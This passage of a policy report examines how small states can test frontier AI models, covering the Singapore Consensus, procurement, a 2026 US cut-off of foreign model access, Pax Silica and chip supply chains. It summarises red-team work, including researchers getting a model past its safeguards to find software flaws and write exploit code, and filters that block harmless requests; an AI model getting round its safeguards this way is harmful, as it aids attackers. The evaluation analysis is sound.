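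A second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, produced a new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). It added society's resilience to AI as a fourth area, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. Casper and Mindermann also wrote a companion report with ten principles for managing agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. The steering committee grew to 14 members, five from Chinese organisations, and contributors now included employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. The new edition is still "not a policy document", but it has a guide for policymakers that sorts the research by problems such as cyber misuse, child safety and mental health.

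Outside Singapore, people have cited the Consensus more visibly than they have used it. In New Delhi, Eileen Donahoe, a former American envoy for digital freedom, mentioned it alongside the International AI Safety Report as a foundation for cooperation. Grants and experiments are hard to trace to the Consensus. It draws on the AI companies' own research agendas, so a company working on one of its priorities may only be following its earlier plans.

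The 2026 edition also weakens the case for voluntary tools. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives for developers and ways to hold them accountable. They consider the science on sexual abuse imagery fairly mature and say the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards. IMDA officials helped produce the text, although contributors did not write on behalf of their employers. If Casper and Mindermann are right, more testing software will do little about products that generate such imagery unless somebody requires companies to use it.

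### What neutrality costs

Singapore can bring the American and Chinese sides together partly because it works with both. The AI Verify Foundation's *About the Foundation* describes a "neutral platform", and its general members have included both Huawei and Meta. Google and Tencent each contributed a case study to the guidance on agents. The press release on the OpenAI agreement also announced a research laboratory run by America's NVIDIA and a robotics project with China's Unitree. IMDA has worked with NIST, the American standards agency, to match AI Verify to American guidance on managing AI risk, which makes compliance easier for companies that operate in both countries.

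As a host that wants all participants to return, Singapore has reasons to avoid demands that any of them would refuse. Such demands could include pressing developers to give its institute models without safeguards, or insisting that joint tests name the model behind each score. In New Delhi, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who now campaigns on AI risk, called for developers to slow down until there is broad scientific agreement on safety. Teo's priorities at the same session were an updated research agenda and better testing tools, which neither the United States nor China has much reason to oppose.

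Singapore's answer, given in the Consensus, is that cooperation on safety research is often in everyone's interest, because an incident in one country can turn people against AI everywhere. This justifies inviting both sides, but it does not help when a safety measure would make one of them lose its lead. Singapore is also less neutral than its role as host suggests. It belongs to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, and it signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI, which Norway and Finland had launched. Joining their call was presumably easier for Singapore than making such a demand alone.

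### The small states' playbook and the ASEAN network

The Forum of Small States gives Singapore an existing audience for its work on AI. In 2022 Singapore proposed a digital branch of the forum, Digital FOSS, where officials in charge of digital policy could compare problems. In 2024 Singapore and Rwanda presented the AI Playbook for Small States at a UN summit in New York.

The original plan was fairly technical. In May 2024 the two governments said the playbook would cover the secure design, development, evaluation and use of AI systems under the constraints that small states face, according to The New Times' *Rwanda, Singapore to lead development of AI governance playbook for small states* (2024). The version they presented that September was a collection of members' good practices in carrying out AI strategies and policies, allAfrica reported. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *Introduction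 of AI Playbook for Small States Covering Best Practices* lists some of the difficulties behind it, including a lack of money and small domestic markets. Training a chatbot to teach mathematics costs about as much in a language with 300,000 speakers as in one with 30 million, but there are far fewer pupils to pay for it.

The playbook shows that Singapore can put a subject on a large group's agenda and produce a text within months. Agreement came easily, though, because a collection of good practices places no obligations on AI companies or great powers.

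Singapore has had to share the lead in Southeast Asia with Malaysia, which launched the ASEAN AI Safety Network when it chaired the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in 2025. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said in New Delhi that the network should outlast changes of government, keep enough expertise to anticipate new risks, and help countries enforce standards that would otherwise be only "strong on paper". Enforcement will be the hardest part, because ASEAN normally decides by consensus and rarely compels its members to act. Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in the international evaluation network, so it could pass on that network's methods to its neighbours and argue for tests in Thai, Vietnamese or Khmer, though they would still depend on Singapore to speak for them.

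### What officials decide when they buy AI

*Small States, Big Signals*, a study the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) published in July 2026, helps to show what a playbook for small states should contain. It draws on workshops and meetings in eleven countries and territories. It concludes that officials make many of the most consequential decisions about AI in procurement offices, supplier contracts and software updates, often informally, without guidance or an approval process. For example, a welfare office might buy ordinary file-management software, and an update might later add an AI feature that summarises each case. If busy staff begin to rely on the summaries, the office is using AI to help decide who gets benefits, although no minister or committee approved it.

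Such workshops are good at uncovering problems but cannot show how common they are, and UNDP did not try to rank the countries. One was Trinidad and Tobago, which has about as many people as Estonia. Participants there pointed out that a government can set conditions in its contracts without waiting for parliament to pass an AI law. In a follow-up that September, UNDP described officials using procurement to ask suppliers harder questions before signing, since accountability is much more difficult to add once a system is in place. Trinidad and Tobago spreads responsibility for AI over several institutions. Rwanda has a similar problem even though it helped write the playbook. UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend* reports that work there showed a need for clearer coordination over AI risks and how officials should escalate them.

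Procurement gives a government leverage only if it can refuse to buy. In GovInsider's *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*, a former minister of the Maldives describes a choice between a foreign company's secret cyclone-prediction model and no early warning. A minister in that position will take the model, however little the company reveals about it. The same article puts the technical staff of small island states' data protection authorities at one to five people, compared with hundreds in Europe. UNDP's *Building Digital Foundations in Small Island Digital States* (2026) also lists rigid procurement that lags behind the technology among the main barriers to better digital services.

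A pensions office that wants a chatbot mostly needs to know what to put in the contract. It might require the supplier to test the chatbot in the local language, report the failures, repeat the tests after every update and hand back the data when the contract ends. Repeating the tests matters a great deal because, if the supplier changes the model every month during a three-year contract, the office will use some 36 versions, and a test before signing covers only one.

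A collection of national strategies can help a minister plan, but it seems to meet only part of this need. The Starter Kit and Moonshot come closer, because the office could write their four risks into a contract and the supplier could run the tests free of charge. Somebody would still have to choose the questions and judge the results, which Saerbeck found hard and which an authority with one technical employee is least able to do. The Forum could help by sharing a few testers among its members and agreeing on standard contract terms, which would give them some of the bargaining power of joint purchasing.

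Singapore also took a more formal route in April 2026, when it proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. It did so at a meeting in Singapore that was expected to draw more than 35 national standards bodies, including those of the United States and China, according to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). The proposal covers benchmarks and red teaming, and it builds on AI Verify, the Starter Kit and the sandbox, according to TechNode Global. Other countries may still rewrite it or vote it down. If they adopt it and their testers use it, Singapore will have reached the fourth step of influence well beyond the evaluation network. A pensions office in Port of Spain could then cite the standard in a tender, even if none of its staff could design the tests.

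## The June 2026 cut-off of foreign access to frontier models

Singapore's testing software and Taiwan's exam questions are useful only if testers can access the models. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American AI company Anthropic to block all foreigners from using its two newest models, and the company switched them off for everyone. Two weeks later OpenAI held back a new model at the government's request. Anthropic's public model and OpenAI's new model were both generally available by 9 July, but foreign governments had seen that they could lose access to a frontier model within hours.

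### From Mythos Preview to the order of 12 June

In early April Anthropic gave about 50 organisations Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The programme, Project Glasswing, let them repair their own code before attackers had similar tools. By 2 June the organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That day the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. In early June President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government up to 30 days with a powerful new model before its wider release (Fortune, 2026).

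On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off Americans too. Its older models stayed available.

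The government acted after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tried could write the same code. But press accounts cited in a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describe a bypass that opened up unrestricted hacking abilities, including attacks on previously unknown flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, and the letter gave no details that anyone could check. An independent tester could have settled much of the dispute by giving the same requests to Fable 5 and a few weaker models.

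By 25 June, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which called this the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies on 26 June and described the limits as voluntary.

Also on 26 June, a second Commerce Department letter let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 followed on 9 July, after the government cleared it.

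In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and a large allocation of computing power. The announcement includes no similar offer to foreign governments.

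### What small democracies had, and what they lost

It is unclear who lost access to Mythos. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment article (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil 2026), says that Anthropic had extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Anthropic's announcement describes the recipients as infrastructure providers and software vendors, names none of them, and mentions governments only as users of the vendors' software.

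Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a list of 14 countries that the Financial Times obtained from an unnamed source. Eight are European: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The others are Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. Only Switzerland and New Zealand have fewer than ten million people. Estonia, Finland, Norway, Costa Rica, Singapore and Taiwan are not on the list, but it is probably incomplete.

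The organisations given access were to use Mythos for defence. A Dutch grid operator in the programme, for example, could have used it to scan the software that runs its substations. That would have made the grid safer, but the Dutch government would have needed separate tests to learn how the model behaves when an attacker uses it.

Some of the newcomers may not yet have had access when the order came, ten days after the announcement, because each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was still discussing arrangements for "secure access", according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. On the day of the order, Anthropic told the agency that it would not get the model. Two American companies, Dragos and Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview, and Outlook Business reported that nobody outside Anthropic seemed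 to know how the company was choosing who had access.

Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few hospitals or ministries can have come to depend on it, and the damage was mostly to confidence. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight, Fortune (2026) reported. In June Brussels had to negotiate access to Mythos with the White House instead of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reported that ENISA had Mythos 5 by 10 September. ENISA had also received two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6-Astra. Estonia, Finland and the Netherlands can benefit from whatever findings ENISA is allowed to share with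 them.

Singapore had less to lose because, as its digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament on 5 May, the government had no access to Mythos and knew of no local bank that did. After the cut-off, an opposition MP, Kenneth Tiong, asked how large a lag behind the frontier Singapore could accept. MDDI (2026) replied on 7 July without giving a figure. It wrote that frontier models help with advanced research and cyber security, but that those are a small share of what people want from AI, and that Singapore would keep up partnerships with several providers.

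That is a reasonable answer for a tax office, but less so for the people who have to defend the office, because attackers will use the best model they can get. Buying from several companies also protects a country better against one company's failure than against the US government, which restricted two of them in the same month.

Not every small country wanted more access for everyone. Finma, the Swiss financial regulator, said that "uncontrolled and immediate availability" of such models would be a systemic risk, because attackers could exploit unknown flaws in nearly all existing software at once (Swissinfo's *Finma Says Immediate Mythos Access Would Pose Systemic Bank Risk*). That view is compatible with wanting Swiss defenders to have the model first. From Finma's standpoint, the problem with the June order is that it restricted access by nationality. As a commentator for the IAPP pointed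 out, the order did not address an American cybercriminal, but it shut out a French or British defender protecting a power station.

### What each kind of access lets a tester conclude

Testers need more than a company defending its own network, which only needs a model that works. How much more depends on what they want to claim from their tests.

| Access | What a tester can find out | What stays uncertain |
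|---|---|---|
| Public product | How it treats ordinary users, in any language the tester knows | What the model could do if its filters failed |
| Early version | Faults the developer can still fix before release | Whether the released version behaves the same way |
| Version without safeguards | What the model is able to do | How hard the safeguards are to get round |
| Internal information | Whether the model trained on the test questions, and which faults the developer knows about | What the developer left out |

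Tests of the public version of Fable 5 can badly understate what the underlying model can do. When the filters block a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Suppose a tester in Tallinn gives Fable 5 a hundred hacking tasks. The filters block 80, and Opus 4.8 solves 20 of those. Fable 5 solves 15 of the remaining 20. The tester records a score of 35%, although the model behind Fable 5 might have solved 90 of the hundred without the filters. A careful tester would use the notices to separate the two models' answers, but would then have only 20 results for Fable 5, all on tasks that the filters had judged harmless.

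With access to Mythos 5 as well, the tester could run the same tasks on a version with fewer safeguards and see what the filters were blocking. A 55-point gap between the two versions would mean that the country's safety from this model depended very heavily on filters, which Anthropic does not expect to be perfect.

Even good access does not guarantee an informative result. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. This is somewhat reassuring, but hours are a poor measure of such work because an outsider cannot tell whether the testers tried ten thousand different attacks or small variations on the same few hundred. Amazon's researchers found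 their narrower bypass within days of the launch.

Small states can buy the first kind of access. Taiwan's evaluation centre could include GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 in its September ranking, which it could not have done in late June. The other three kinds require a developer to agree.

### Voluntary access and legal access

Britain has better access than any small state, but its access also depends on agreement. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. For nearly three years the companies' goodwill was enough, and the institute found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Then in late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies finished their own reviews.

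The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models from British testers because it wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted another explanation, "because they're American companies". Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the British. The White House dropped the request after 17 days. American developers can again show Britain their models early without going against the administration's wishes, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

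Even seventeen days without access can matter, because early testing has to happen before the public launch. If American agencies take the full 30 days that the June executive order allows and the company launches on day 31, British testers who have to wait for them to finish get the model on the same day as the public. They can still report faults, but criminals may already be looking for the same ones.

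In September the White House had only made a request, but in June the Commerce Department claimed legal authority for the letter. It relied on its power to control emerging technologies essential to national security and on rules about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also told companies in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls less than three weeks after imposing them, so judges may never decide whether it had the power to impose them.

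Winning such a case might not help foreign testers much, since OpenAI, and in September both companies, complied with a request alone. By July, Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly needed the government's approval for the lists of partners who get their most capable cyber models. The White House calls participation voluntary, but the sources cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* disagree. If approval is required, an Estonian institute that wanted an early version of a model would have to persuade the developer and then the US government.

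### Testing open-weight models

Nobody can take back an open-weight model once an institute has downloaded it. Testers can remove its safeguards, repeat a test as often as they like and publish the results without asking permission. They still don't get the developer's internal records unless the developer publishes them.

The drawback is that open-weight models lag behind the leading American ones. When Switzerland was still trying to get into Glasswing, Swissinfo quoted an estimate that China's best models were about seven months behind those leaders, perhaps slightly more. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but Chinese companies do not publish the weights of everything they build, so the open-weight lag is probably that long or somewhat longer. Forecasts about Mythos are similar. MDDI told Singapore's parliament in May that open models would probably match its abilities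 "within months", and Anthropic wrote in June that many other companies would have models of this class in 6 to 12 months.

With a seven-month lag from early April, an institute limited to open-weight models could not have examined abilities like those of Mythos Preview until November. By then Glasswing members had been using Mythos Preview itself for more than half a year, so any warning from the institute about new dangers would have come late.

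Institutes can still answer some urgent questions with older models. One of the weaker models that found the same flaws as Fable 5 was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which usually publishes its models' weights. If an institute in Helsinki or Bern had had access to Amazon's requests, it could have run them on Kimi and told its government within a day or two that people could already find the flaws without Fable 5. An institute that gives each new open-weight model the same hacking tasks can also estimate when a given ability will be free to everyone. A hospital deciding how fast to replace its old software may care more about that date than about the best model's score.

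US policy has so far not restricted this route. The pre-release review that American officials were finalising in August covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

### Relying on a larger ally's results

Singapore took this course with Mythos. MDDI explained in May that the government could not run its own tests without the model, so it relied on published evaluations, threat intelligence, and partners who had access. This approach costs little, and the partners' testers are often better equipped than a small institute would be.

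But a small state that relies on an ally's tests also inherits the ally's choice of questions. British testers might establish that a model's safeguards hold up in English, but they are unlikely to try Estonian, although the international network's joint tests found that safeguards can be much weaker in one language than in another. A small state gets more from an ally's report if it also runs the ally's test in its own language on the public product. It should also ask for the number of attempts, the type of access and a sample of transcripts, because a summary such as "strong safeguards" could be based on thorough or superficial testing.

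The larger problem is that allies' interests change. Chatham House, a London think tank, considers aligning with one AI superpower sometimes the most rational option for states with limited technical capacity or an acute security threat. But alignment leaves the junior partner little room for manoeuvre when the superpower's priorities shift. Countries that rely on Britain faced a further difficulty in September, because Britain's own access depends on the United States. Britain and the United States are not really independent sources when both get their information from the same American companies.

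### The EU's legal powers

Unlike Britain, the European Union has a law, the AI Act, that places duties on companies offering general-purpose models in its market. The European Commission has had the power to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the model's API or to its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

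On paper, this is much stronger than goodwill. Estonia, Finland and the Netherlands have it as EU members, but they cannot use it alone. An Estonian institute that suspects a fault would have to interest the Commission's AI Office in the case. Singapore, Taiwan and Costa Rica are outside the EU and lack even this indirect route.

The law also works best on models that companies want to sell in Europe. The Commission can do little about a model that its developer keeps out of the EU, and the US government may require developers to keep the most dangerous models out. If the June order had still been in force in August, Anthropic could not have met a Commission demand for Mythos 5 without breaking the American order. As a company based in San Francisco, it would probably have obeyed the US government and contested the EU fine.

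ENISA got access in September through discussions between Anthropic and the Commission. The new powers may have helped indirectly, but ENISA's job is cyber defence, and nothing in Newman's account suggests that the Commission had to compel anyone.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

The value of these fallbacks depends on how the technology develops. Winter-Levy and his co-authors build four scenarios from two variables, the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", their name for how far the best systems are ahead of cheaper ones, such as open-source models.

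They call the combination of fast progress and a large gap Chokepoint World. In this scenario, a single company or a small group builds systems that others cannot copy, partly because the leading companies have learned to block distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips and has strong reasons to ration the best models. The other three scenarios are Tiered Access (slow progress, large gap), Transform or Die (fast progress, small gap) and Adopt for Advantage (slow progress, small gap).

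The paper acknowledges that the two variables are not fully independent, as the open-weight lag shows. The same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. If the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every seven months, an open-weight model seven months behind can handle tasks half as long. If it doubles every three and a half months, that model can handle tasks only a quarter as long. A seven-month lag could therefore occur in any of the four worlds.

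In Chokepoint World, a small evaluator has almost no way to test the best models for dangerous capabilities. It can test only models still sold to the public and any open-weight models, all of which are far behind. Its time might be better spent recording attacks as they happen and checking whether the country's own systems withstand them. Access to the best models would depend on bargaining by the rest of the government. The paper recommends finding a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut the country off, but only a few small states have one.

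Forethought, a research group, suggests that countries could also gain leverage by building secure data centres for AI companies in return for guaranteed access, using so much AI that cutting them off becomes costly, and buying shares in the companies. These measures would give a company reasons to defend its foreign customers. They would not have stopped the June order, which applied to foreigners regardless of where they or the servers were. A country of five million people is also unlikely to buy enough AI, or a large enough stake in a company, to matter to the US government.

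Tiered Access is more favourable, because there is time to negotiate and a test stays valid for longer. Preparation is worthwhile in this case. ENISA spent part of June working out secure arrangements for a model it then did not get. An institute that already has a secure room, vetted staff and an agreed procedure for reporting faults could start on the day a developer grants access. It would still have to offer something the developer cannot easily get elsewhere, and tests in a small language may not be enough for the top tier.

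In Transform or Die, models as good as the best are free to download, so evaluators can test nearly everything, but criminals have the same access. Test results also go out of date within months. An institute with a dozen staff would have to automate most of its work, even though automated judges missed many unacceptable answers in the network's tests. It would probably do best to keep a short list of tests that could change a government decision, run them on every important release and have people check a sample of the automated scores.

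Adopt for Advantage suits small evaluators best. Cheap models are nearly as good as the best ones and change slowly, so an institute can run long studies of how a chatbot performs in a Finnish clinic or a Costa Rican school. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning*, an earlier Carnegie paper, that the race middle powers can compete in, and even lead, is adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Evaluation would be a practical part of that, since an office that knows which tasks a chatbot fails at can use it for the others.

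Late 2026 has features of more than one of the four worlds. Progress is fast and Washington has shown that it will ration models, which points to Chokepoint World. But the public got Fable 5 back within three weeks, and by September a European agency had Mythos 5, which looks more like tiered access. A small institute doesn't have the resources for four strategies. Tests that run on any model, and that it keeps up to date using open-weight models, would be useful in all four worlds, though least useful in the first.

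### Joint action on cyber risk

Most small states will not get early access to the most capable cyber models, whichever scenario comes true. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers are stronger when they work together. The case for cooperation is stronger in cyber defence than in most of AI governance, because countries run much of the same software. A flaw in widely used database software threatens banks in Tallinn and Wellington equally, and a repair made by anyone helps both.

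Anthropic's experience with Glasswing supports this. Mythos found flaws faster than people could deal with them, and the bottleneck is now checking the findings, warning the software's maintainers and getting the repairs installed, none of which requires the model. If ten countries divided a thousand suspected flaws among their emergency response teams, each would have a hundred to check, and all ten would get the results. A country without access to Mythos could earn early warnings by helping with these checks. But the partners with access would need to trust it with details of unrepaired flaws, and every added member makes a leak more likely.

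The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky responded to the cut-off by calling on the EU to cooperate with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. In July, Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described the UN's new dialogue on AI as a foundation for such cooperation, and warned that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence everyone needs in a shared crisis. Governments also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme at the G7, where small states have no seat. The article expects the idea to increase fears of a gap between countries with and without access.

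Britain is the obvious coordinator because it already coordinates the evaluation network, and several other national institutes use Inspect, its free testing software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain's institute could act as an honest broker on technical matters, since it belongs to neither AI superpower. They also want the institute to rely less on early access to models and do more research on subjects such as identifying and tracing AI agents, which would give small partners something Washington cannot withdraw.

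A coordinator that still wants American models before release, however, has reasons to be careful about sharing what it learns. If British testers find that a new model can break into the systems of a Baltic power company, Estonia needs to know at once. But the developer may have shared the model in confidence, and the White House has already objected to Britain seeing such models before American agencies had finished with them. Estonia should ask in advance for the terms on which Britain may pass on a warning.

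## Supply-chain partnerships: Pax Silica, Dutch lithography and Taiwanese chips

The Netherlands and Taiwan are two of the few small states whose place in the supply chain might make Washington reluctant to cut them off from AI models. American companies train their frontier models on chips that Taiwan's TSMC makes with machines from the Dutch company ASML. In 2026 the Netherlands joined Singapore in Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain partnership, and Taiwan endorsed its principles without signing. If control of a vital supply can win a small state influence over AI, the Netherlands and Taiwan should have that influence.

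### From shared values to trusted suppliers

Pax Silica chooses countries more for what they can supply, buy or finance than for how they govern. Small democracies used to enter technology partnerships mainly because of how they governed. The Freedom Online Coalition, which began at a conference in The Hague in 2011, is for governments that promise to protect human rights online. Digital Nations, which began in London in 2014 as the D5, brings together governments known for their digital services. Its charter commits them to open standards, open-source software and open government.

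| Partnership | Founders | Members | One concrete output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom Online Coalition | The Netherlands, Estonia, Sweden, Kenya, the United States and others | About 40 governments | The Tallinn Agenda of 2014, a set of commitments on human rights online |
| Digital Nations | Estonia, Israel, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom | Ten governments | Principles of 2018 for governments' own use of AI, such as measuring its effects and explaining its decisions |
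| Pax Silica | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States | 24 countries and the EU | A statement on AI policy of June 2026, with 35 signatories |

Small states were able to lead the older groups. The Dutch started the Freedom Online Coalition, and Estonia was chairing it when it adopted the Tallinn Agenda. But the members mostly promised things they already believed in, and neither group controlled anything that a great power or a large company needed.

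### What Pax Silica's signatories promise

Seven countries signed the *Pax Silica Declaration* in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The declaration is meant to make supply chains more reliable, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and "frontier foundation models". The signatories want to depend less on unreliable suppliers, respond together to dumping, and protect sensitive technology from outside control. China is plainly the main concern, though the text does not name it.

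The Pax Silica declaration contains almost no obligations. Its signatories "encourage", "seek" and "intend", and it sets no deadlines, budget or penalties. The most relevant line for AI testers is a promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. That promise gave little protection. The cut-off of foreign access in June 2026 shut out British, Japanese and Singaporean users six months after their governments had signed.

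NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, published at the launch, printed a harsher version of the declaration. That version mentions President Trump's call for American leadership, "coercive dependencies" and "countries or entities of concern". The softer text on the Lithuanian government's website has "excessive dependencies" instead and leaves out both Trump and the countries of concern. A government that trades heavily with China would probably find the softer text easier to sign. It is unclear who obtained the change. The Europeans who joined later may have had no part in it, since Asia Times quoted the softer wording in an article on what the declaration offers Japan and South Korea.

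### What the 2026 meetings decided

The second Pax Silica summit took place in Washington on 25 and 26 June, while the cut-off was still in force. OCAC News reports that nine new signatories joined that week, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, but MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counts ten. The 35 countries that signed the separate statement on AI committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. They also agreed to explore exporting AI technology together, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

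On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration in San Francisco, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026). The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United Kingdom. The signatories proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, industrial hubs and technology security. The declaration extends the cooperation to ports, power systems and digital platforms but has no common list of controlled technologies and no binding export rules, according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026).

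In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the money Congress had approved or how much the department had spent.

Taiwan, the leading maker of advanced chips, is a "non-signatory participant" in Pax Silica because its diplomatic exclusion has kept it from signing the declaration. At the launch, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, asked a Taiwanese reporter for "a little bit of room to let sensitive conversations unfold", according to the Taipei Times. In January, Taiwan's representatives signed a joint statement with the United States endorsing the declaration's principles, and its deputy digital minister attended the June summit.

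The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign until 23 June 2026 (Gore-Langton, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, 2026). The government had wanted to act with its European partners. The Netherlands was not among the ten in San Francisco either, but de Leeuw and Rezvani, in *Nederland slaapwandelt de Amerikaanse AI-hegemonie in*, wrote in December that it was about to sign that declaration too. They object that parliament has no vote on either text because neither is a treaty, and that Pax Silica conflicts with the digital autonomy Dutch politicians say they want. The European Commission, in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), takes the opposite view, that such cooperation contributes to Europe's technological sovereignty.

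### Members that are not democracies

Qatar and the UAE are monarchies whose people cannot vote the government out. V-Dem has for years classed India and Singapore as electoral autocracies, though both score better in other ratings. Bahrain, another monarchy, has signed the AI statement but has not joined Pax Silica. Canada, a democracy and US ally, is also outside Pax Silica.

Neither version of the declaration mentions democracy or human rights, so the autocracies are not breaking any promise. But Pax Silica is not a democratic alliance, and a small democracy cannot rely on its form of government to stay in good standing. In practice, a "trusted" partner is one that the US government trusts. The older groups were not perfectly democratic either. Tunisia joined the Freedom Online Coalition after its revolution and has since slid back into autocracy. That slide embarrassed the coalition,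 whereas Qatar's system of government is irrelevant to Pax Silica.

An autocracy has also brought the partnership one of its more interesting ideas. In February the Emirati company G42 proposed a system that would continuously show where its American AI chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The system could matter well beyond trade, because any future agreement to limit the training of dangerous models would depend on knowing where the chips are. G42 has an obvious motive, since American officials worry that chips sold to the Gulf could end up helping China.

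### Why ASML and TSMC are hard to replace

A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer. Light with a shorter wavelength can print a finer pattern. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. A laser produces this light by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with extremely smooth mirrors made by the German company Zeiss. ASML and its suppliers took about two decades to make this work in a factory, and no other company sells EUV machines.

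ASML also dominates the market for older deep ultraviolet machines, which use 193-nanometre light, though Japan's Nikon makes them too. Chinese chipmakers can use these machines to produce fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times, although the process is slow and wasteful, so the United States wants to restrict these machines as well.

Samsung and Intel can buy the same machines as TSMC, so much of TSMC's advantage comes from experience in getting a very long process right. If making a chip takes 1,000 steps and one failed step ruins it, a 99.99% success rate at each step means about 90% of the chips work, while a 99.9% rate means only about 37% do. A rival with identical equipment but the lower success rate could therefore pay more than twice as much for each working chip.

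ASML and TSMC both depend on American technology. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego develops and makes light sources for ASML's machines, and TSMC uses American equipment and design software. In 2020 the United States barred chipmakers that use American equipment from making Huawei's chips without a licence, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, one of its largest customers.

### A Dutch export decision, step by step

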